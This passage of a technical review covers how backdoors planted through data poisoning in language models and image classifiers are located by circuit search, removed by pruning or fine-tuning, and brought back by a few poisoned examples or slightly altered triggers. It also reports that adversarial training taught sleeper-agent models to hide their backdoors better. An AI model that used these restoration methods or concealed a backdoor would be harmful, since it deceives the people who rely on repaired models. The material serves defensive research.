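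The random sets should also contain the same kinds of components as the circuit. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* selected five attention heads in GPT-2 Small, four of them from the first two layers, where any head might be unusually important. The study therefore drew a second group of random heads from the same layers as the selected heads. Ablating the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads from any layer and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers.

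Log-probability is also more sensitive than ASR. If a random deletion lowers the probability of the attacker's reply from 99% to 60%, the model may still give that reply every time, leaving ASR at 100%. The random sets that left the backdoor in TopKLoRA adapters intact as measured by ASR could still have weakened it.

#### What a random set cannot rule out

Ablating a set of components can do more harm than ablating a random set just because the model uses those components for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this with circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks. Ablating a task's circuit generally did more harm than ablating a random set with the same mix of components. But ablating a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for circuits found by one method and 5.4 for those found by another. Circuits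 made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

A defender needs to measure clean performance as well as compare the results with random deletions. In the single-layer adapters, deleting random sets of units left the backdoor almost intact, which shows that the search had found units that mattered. But deleting the units it found also removed most of the model's ability to follow instructions.

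### Backdoors planted in known units

A random comparison can show that the search did better than chance, but not that it found the right units. To check whether it did, Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to decide in advance where the backdoor would go. This technique, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), lets researchers choose which training examples may change which parts of a network. Masiak and colleagues followed a version from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which sets the gradients for everything outside the chosen parts to zero before each update.

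In the nine-layer adapters, the 500 triggered examples could update only the first few units in each of the 63 adapted matrices. These units, called the planted set, also learned ordinary behaviour because the other examples updated every unit. Deleting the whole planted set stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 new prompts, which confirmed that the backdoor depended on these units.

The researchers then ran their usual search. The table gives medians over three adapters, or two for the narrowest setting because the search found no circuit in the third.

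| Planted units per matrix | Planted units in total | Units in the circuit found | Share of circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance | Planted sets sufficient alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% | 0 of 2 |

At the widest setting, about 49 of the 50 units in a typical circuit were in the right place, although in one adapter only 57% were. The search was not generally biased toward the first eight units of a matrix. In otherwise identical adapters trained without routing, those units made up only 11% of the circuit, close to the 12.5% expected by chance.

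With one or two planted units per matrix, more than half of the circuit's units were outside the planted set, and no triggered example had updated them. The share inside was still far above chance, and deleting the circuit still stopped the backdoor with little or no loss of instruction-following. But a defender who assumed that every unit in the circuit had learned the backdoor would be wrong about most of them. Some of the units outside the planted set presumably help the adapter produce any reply, which matters for the sufficiency test but not for removal.

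#### Several circuits for one backdoor

When only the planted set remained, the backdoor worked in just 2 of 11 adapters (last column of the table). This is surprising, because a backdoor confined to that set should work without the rest of the adapter. Yet in all 11, the researchers found a smaller circuit within the planted set that passed both tests. Keeping the best 10 to 30 planted units brought the ASR close to 100%, and adding more lowered it again. Some planted units must therefore suppress the attacker's reply when the rest of the adapter is missing.

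Masiak and colleagues also see this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that several groups of units can produce the same reply. A separate experiment on single-layer adapters supports this interpretation more directly. When the search went through units in random order instead of starting with the weakest, it still found circuits that passed both tests. But circuits from different runs shared only 7–23% of their combined units, including three to nine units that appeared in every circuit.

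The adapter with five strong units shows how this can happen. Any three of the five can produce the reply, and deleting any three stops it, so ten different circuits pass both tests. If the adapter instead had two complete parallel paths, deleting one would leave the other working. Any of the ten circuits will do for removal, but the backdoor may not have a unique circuit.

#### Routing as a defence

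Gradient routing could also help a defender who knows that some of her training data is harmful. Shilov and colleagues directed biology articles into a reserved part of a 254-million-parameter model, then deleted that part to remove the knowledge. The technique made training on other subjects about 6% less efficient. Its main advantage over discarding the examples labeled harmful is that harmful examples she fails to label also tend to update the reserved part.

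Masiak and colleagues labelled all 500 poisoned examples, so their experiment does not test whether a defender who had identified only half of them could capture the rest in this way.

### Comparison with models that were never poisoned

Retention compares a model's scores before and after the deletion, so it would not show any harm the poisoned examples had already done to ordinary answers. Masiak and colleagues therefore also trained matching versions of their gemma-2-2b models without the poisoned examples. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for answers to held-out instructions from the same collection as the training data.

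| Layers adapted | Clean twin | Backdoored model | After deleting the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.76 | 2.78 | 1.66 |
| Nine | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| All | 3.47 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

The backdoored models scored about the same as their clean twins, so poisoning had not made them worse at following instructions. With nine layers adapted, deleting the circuit left the model 0.08 points below its twin (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13), which suggests a small but real loss. With all layers adapted, deleting the circuit caused no detectable loss.

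The single-layer models lost 1.10 points, well over half of what they had gained from the adapter. Retention ranged from 0.00 to 0.93 across the five adapters, and the best results came from small circuits. Adding units to the layer did not solve the problem. In the earlier runs, single-layer adapters with 1,792 units had a median retention of 0.45, compared with 0.94 for nine-layer adapters with 2,016 units. Perhaps a single layer has to use the same units for ordinary answers and the backdoor. The larger Qwen2.5-7B kept its instruction-following even with one adapted layer, but its adapter had improved the original model less, so there was less to lose and the retention figures are less precise.

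The comparison with the twins covers only prompts with the harmless tag. On triggered prompts, Masiak and colleagues checked whether the hateful phrase appeared in the first 40 tokens. A model that produced nonsense on every triggered prompt would pass this check, just as a reworded refusal passed the one in *Backdoor Attribution*. Rating both the repaired models' and their twins' answers to triggered prompts would show whether the repaired models now respond to the trigger as they would to an ordinary tag.

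### Deleting the whole adapter or training it again

A much simpler defence is to discard the adapter. This restores the original model exactly, and the defender does not need to know the trigger or even whether there is a backdoor. However, the model loses everything the adapter taught it. For gemma-2-2b, the rating would fall to 1.02, close to the lowest possible score. Deleting the circuit from a nine-layer TopKLoRA adapter leaves a rating of 3.06, so that adapter is worth repairing. For ordinary LoRA on the same layers, with a retention of 0.28, repairing the adapter is only somewhat better than discarding it. Discarding it would also lose little if the original model already followed instructions well.

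The defender could also train a new adapter. TopKLoRA has to be in place before fine-tuning, so she controlled the training and probably still has the data. Once she knows the trigger tag, she can find and delete the 500 examples that contain it, then retrain. This would give her the clean twin, which scored slightly higher than the repaired nine-layer model. Circuit removal makes more sense if retraining is too expensive, or if the poisoned examples are hard to recognise even though she can produce triggered prompts.

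TopKLoRA cannot help with a backdoor that was already in the downloaded model, because the defender examines and deletes only units of the adapter. It also requires its own software. *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, the notes interpretable-finetuning published with 15 of the adapters, states that a standard program loads them without an error but runs them as ordinary LoRA. The backdoor may then not appear, so someone who measured only the ASR could mistake incorrect loading for successful removal.

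The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and Masiak and colleagues did not train ordinary LoRA adapters at that size for comparison. Their trigger was always a fixed tag, and the attacker's reply was always a fixed phrase. SafeSeek's weaker results on news stories rewritten as poetry suggest that backdoors with more varied triggers may be harder to confine to a few units.

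## Whether removed backdoors return after further training

The owner of a repaired model may well train it again, for instance to teach it a new task. When researchers say that a removed backdoor can come back, they may mean any of three things:

- **Return after clean training:** the attack success rate (ASR) rises again although the new training data contain no triggers.
- **Fast relearning:** a few triggered examples restore the backdoor, and a clean twin would need more of them to learn it.
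- **Reactivation:** an altered version of the trigger works on the repaired model without any further training.

An owner could accidentally bring back a removed backdoor by training the model further on clean data. An attacker can exploit fast relearning only if they can slip examples into the new training data, while reactivation requires only control over an input. Most of the evidence is about fast relearning in image classifiers.

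### Clean training after a repair

Fine-Pruning provides some evidence that removed backdoors don't return after further training on clean data. The method ends with fine-tuning on clean data, which further lowered the attack success rate on the speech and traffic sign tasks.

A backdoor may be more likely to return if the defence weakens neurons without deleting them, as DeCNIP and Adversarial Weight Masking do. Suppose a defender multiplies the output of the shared neuron from the Fine-Pruning example, ReLU(x + 2t), by 0.1. The network still answers B when the total exceeds 0.5. The table shows what happens if further training raises the multiplier again.

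| Multiplier | Clean A | Clean B | A with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01, so A | 0.1, so A | 0.21, so A |
| 0.3 | 0.03, so A | 0.3, so A | 0.63, so B |
| 0.6 | 0.06, so A | 0.6, so B | 1.26, so B |

Clean training raises the multiplier because the network misclassifies clean B pictures. The backdoor returns when the multiplier reaches about 0.24, well before it reaches 0.5, where the network classifies clean B pictures correctly. A real defence usually preserves most of the clean performance, so clean training would tend to strengthen the weakened neurons less. Still, a backdoor can return this way even when the training data contains no triggered examples.

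Other evidence cited on this question concerns backdoors that were still active when further training began. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), their backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke the unwanted behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoors better.

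Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found similar persistence under ordinary training. They gave six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, including two Gaperon models, up to eight backdoors each. As a control, they trained the models on about 84 million tokens of web text without triggers, and the backdoors kept working. Souly and colleagues, however, saw an attack success rate fall slowly under clean training, so the amount of training may matter.

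Pruning before clean training does not help if it misses the backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) took a backdoored model that retrieves documents for a search agent, removed 30% of its weights by magnitude, and fine-tuned it on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 epochs (passes through the data). The trigger still lowered the score of the agent's answers by 23 to 30 points on two sets of questions. The backdoor had survived the pruning rather than returning during fine-tuning.

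### Restoring a backdoor with ten images or fewer

The most thorough relearning experiments are by Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted four backdoors in image classifiers, repaired the networks with several defences, and then trained the repaired networks for five epochs on 1,000 images. Between 1 and 10 of those images contained the trigger and had the attacker's label, and the rest were clean.

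Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) was the only pruning defence tested. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the network on clean images in different ways. BTI reconstructs the trigger, adds it to correctly labelled images, and fine-tunes the network on these as well as on clean images. The tests also included "exact purification", which does the same with the real trigger, so the defender must know it.

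The next table gives the ASR (%) before and after the retraining for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. The number of triggered images used in the retraining is in brackets. SSBA is a nearly invisible trigger that varies from image to image.

| Network | BadNets (5) | Blend (1) | SSBA (10) | Clean-label (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
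| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI | 1.1 → 100 | 0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |

Every defence that lacked the real trigger failed this test. The ANP networks had 94% clean accuracy after retraining, about the same as before the repair, so their owner would have had no warning. The clean twin barely learned the backdoors from the same images, which shows that the repaired networks had kept something from the original attack.

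#### How large the head start is

The clean network's low attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on how few triggered images Min and colleagues used. They write that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor from so few examples, but their appendix explains that they kept the numbers low to ensure this. Using ten BadNets images instead of five would have raised the clean network's ASR significantly.

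A pruned network relearned the BadNets backdoor completely from five images, while a clean one would start to learn it from about ten. This difference may matter little in practice, since an attacker who can insert five images can probably insert ten. Comparing the five images with the 2,500 originally used to plant the backdoor would greatly exaggerate the difference. A better test would measure how many triggered images each network needs to reach a given attack success rate, such as 50%, but the paper doesn't report this.

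#### Pruning compared with fine-tuning

Pruning was slightly better than most of the fine-tuning defences at keeping backdoors from returning on ResNet-18, but this advantage was not consistent across networks. Over the four main combinations of network and poisoning rate, the attack success rate after retraining averaged about 82% for the pruning method ANP and 85% for the fine-tuning method FST.

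More heavily poisoned networks relearned their backdoors more completely. Averaged across the three attacks tested at every poisoning rate, the attack success rate of networks pruned with ANP returned to 45% when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the images, 79% at 5% and 90% at 10%.

In one case, the backdoor did not return after pruning. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of the Blend backdoor rose only from 0.3% to 0.8% in the network pruned with ANP, while the clean network's rose to 2.8%. I-BAU and FST had also removed this backdoor, but the same single image restored its ASR to 99.9% in both cases. Pruning can therefore be more durable than fine-tuning, although one backdoor at one poisoning rate is limited evidence.

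These results probably describe ANP at its best, because Min and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported the one that best combined low ASR with high clean accuracy. They did not retrain networks repaired with Fine-Pruning, Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) or the other neuron scores, and they left ANP out of their tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Every retraining set also included triggered images, so the experiments do not show the effect of retraining on clean images alone.

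### Why a repair can be shallow

An ASR near zero means that the trigger almost never changes the network's answer, but it doesn't measure how close the trigger comes to doing so. Suppose the trigger works whenever a network's internal score for the attacker's label exceeds 5, and the backdoored network has a score of 10. One defence lowers the score to 4 and another lowers it to −30. Both resulting networks have an ASR of zero, but a small change to the weights could push the first back over the threshold.

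Min and colleagues measured something similar by mixing the weights of the repaired and backdoored networks:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × repaired weights

At t = 1 this is the repaired network, and at t = 0 it is the backdoored one. In the example, the network with a score of 4 has a mixed score of 10 − 6t, so its backdoor returns once t falls below 0.83. The other network's score is 10 − 40t, and its backdoor stays off until t falls below 0.125. (The example assumes that the score changes in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of a real network.)

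After exact purification, the attack success rate stayed at 2% or less until backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture of purified and backdoored weights. With the other defences, it tended to exceed 20% once the backdoored share passed half. Min and colleagues conclude that most defences leave the network's weights too close to the backdoored ones, and that retraining on triggered images can easily restore the backdoor.

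A pruned network's weights differ from the backdoored ones only in the neurons that the defender removed, so lowering t in this mixing restores more of those neurons' original weights. DeCNIP's damping factors do the same in language models. The backdoor returned at a much smaller share of the original weights in Qwen3 than in Llama-3.1, so the distance to the backdoor differs between models.

#### Zeroed channels can restart

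How the defender carries out the pruning may matter too. In networks with batch normalisation, ANP sets a channel's scale to zero and leaves the filter before it unchanged. The channel's output before the ReLU is

γz + β

where z is the filter's normalised response, γ is the scale and β is the shift. Pruning sets γ to 0, but the gradient for γ is

∂L/∂γ = (∂L/∂output) × z

which need not be 0. If the trigger makes z large, a few triggered images can raise γ quickly, and the filter that detects the trigger is ready to use. A negative β can prevent this by keeping the ReLU that follows switched off.

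If Min and colleagues let the scales of pruned channels change during retraining, that could explain some of the backdoor's recovery after ANP. A defender can prevent such changes by deleting the channels or holding their scales at zero, so that the backdoor would have to re-form in the remaining neurons.

#### A direction that pruning leaves in place

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* offers a related explanation for vision-language models. In this study, the attacker changes only the adapter. The researchers subtracted the adapter's original weights from the backdoored ones to find what fine-tuning had changed, then broke this change into its main directions.

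They did the same for an adapter fine-tuned on clean data and compared the two sets. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most directions in the backdoored adapter were within 30° of those in the clean one, but with each of the six attacks, one direction was more than 70° away. Removing such "hijacked" directions reduced the ASR to about zero, so they are necessary for the backdoor. Keeping only the hijacked directions also produced a low ASR, so they depend on other parts of the change.

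The researchers then measured how much of each hijacked direction was left after a defence:

r = (squared size along the direction after the defence) / (squared size before)

If the size falls from 3 to 2.9, r is 2.9² / 3² ≈ 0.93. Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and ordinary fine-tuning all had an r of at least 0.93, so they hardly affected the direction. But many of those repairs left a high ASR. The measure would be more informative about shallow repairs if the researchers reported it only for those that brought the ASR close to zero.

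### Retraining pruned language models

In the same study, researchers repaired backdoored LLaVA adapters with Fine-Pruning and CLP, then trained them on poisoned data again. As few as 50 poisoned examples were enough to bring back a high ASR. This fits the results on image classifiers, but 50 examples might also plant the backdoor in a clean adapter, since the whole dataset for the original attack had only 3,000 examples, including clean ones. The language model stayed fixed throughout, so the result concerns a backdoor in a small added module.

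In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned neurons, though not to remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the original task.

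In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, pruning half the neurons lowered the F1 score for finding names from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915, and eight epochs to 0.928.

The pruned model relearned the task in two epochs, but this is not evidence that traces of the ability survived the pruning. The retraining data contained many labelled place names, and the model had originally learned the task in only three epochs, so two is not remarkably fast. A fair comparison would be to train an equally pruned model that had never learned the task.

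The results for DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, also raise doubts about the choice of neurons. Pruning the place-name neurons lowered its F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues write that they expected random pruning to do more damage, but random pruning should have done less if the ranking had found the neurons most important to the task. The randomly pruned model also recovered, reaching 0.453 after eight epochs.

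The study is more informative about where a relearned ability ends up. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer contained 22% of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it contained 9%, and an earlier layer had the largest share, at 20%. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Maltese", "Palestinian" and "Damascus".

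If a backdoor moved in the same way, a defender who checked only the neurons she had pruned would not notice its return. She would have to test the retrained model with the trigger, or search for the circuit again.

### Altered triggers

An attacker who cannot influence the training may still be able to change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that slightly altered triggers often worked on repaired models that no longer responded to the original ones. The neurons most involved in the backdoor still responded to images containing the trigger much as they had before the repair. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the defences left the backdoors dormant.

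None of the defences tested works by pruning, so the finding cannot be applied directly to pruned models. Altered triggers also worked on many clean models, although less often than on repaired ones. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make almost any image classifier mislabel it, so part of the altered triggers' success is not due to a surviving backdoor.

Min and colleagues ran a similar experiment on five kinds of repaired network. They added small changes to triggered images, designed to affect the answers as retraining would. The ASR rose by 66 percentage points on average, while clean networks were hardly affected. When they reused changes designed for one defence on networks repaired with another, the ASR averaged 32%.

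The contrast with clean networks is weaker evidence than it appears because it largely results from the method's design. The researchers' initial version also fooled a clean network, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on a network repaired by exact purification, which they used as a substitute for a clean one. The contrast still shows that repaired networks have weaknesses that clean ones lack, but these are not necessarily the original backdoor.

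### Making a repair last

Exact purification is a good option for a defender who knows the trigger. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored networks for 20 epochs on clean images, adding the real trigger to a tenth of them and keeping the correct labels. In the ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoning, the average ASR was only 2.2% even after the retraining with triggered images. An equivalent repair for a language model would require triggered prompts and correct answers, which SafeSeek's defender already has, but the image results do not guarantee that the repair would last in a language model.

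#### Moving further from the backdoored weights

For a defender without the trigger, Min and colleagues propose Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It starts from the backdoored network and trains on clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the current weights W and moves them a distance ρ towards the original backdoored weights W₀, which gives W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.
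2. It calculates the gradient of the error at this point, where the backdoor is stronger.
3. It applies that gradient to W.

Ordinary fine-tuning stops improving once the trigger no longer works. PAM keeps improving because the trigger still works at the nearby point, so the weights keep moving away from the backdoor. The table shows how ρ affects the Blend backdoor, with clean accuracy measured before retraining.

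| ρ | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 33.3% | 94.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 92.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 92.0% |

These results support the closeness explanation, since the repair was more durable when PAM used points nearer to the backdoored weights. The reconstructed triggers cannot fully explain PAM's durability, because BTI uses the same triggers and its networks returned to an average ASR of 92%, compared with 4.6% for PAM's.

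PAM loses more accuracy on harder datasets. Min and colleagues report a loss of around 2%, which is accurate for CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the SSBA backdoor also returned to an ASR of 14%. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they used a ρ of 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a real defender would not know which attack was used. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ by how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to lose. They did not test PAM, which is a fine-tuning method, on a pruned network.

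#### Removing the hijacked direction

The defence proposed in the vision-language study, OrthoPurify, removes the suspicious directions from the weights. The defender needs the adapter's original weights, which are often public, and a few clean examples. She fine-tunes the original adapter on these for 2 to 16 steps, which is enough to show the directions that clean training would take. She then subtracts any direction in the suspect adapter's change that is more than 50° from them:

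repaired weights = backdoored weights − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

ΔW is the change made by the suspect fine-tuning, and D contains the directions to remove. Removing them left r at or below 0.17, much lower than after pruning. A low r means the repair changed the direction it targeted, but testing whether the backdoor is harder to relearn requires retraining the model on triggered examples alongside a clean twin.

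#### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could plant a backdoor of her own and then train the model to ignore its trigger, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

In their experiments, unlearning one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also stopped the one for French, as did unlearning backdoors that made the output all capitals or all lower case. In Gaperon-8B, suppression also occurred between the French and German backdoors from pretraining, and between those and a lower-case backdoor the team planted later. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", usually survived when the team unlearned other kinds.

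To explain the differences, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every attention head and MLP. A removal suppressed another backdoor when its pattern of changes was similar to that of removing the other backdoor directly. A defender can't use this to predict whether her removal will suppress an unknown backdoor, because she would have to remove that backdoor first to get its pattern. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the team acknowledges that the models may simply have learned to ignore phrases of that kind.

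*Backdoor in the Loop* tried the approach on the document-retrieval model, but it failed. Unlearning cut the success rate of the defender's own backdoor from 100% to 0%, but the attacker's backdoor still worked.
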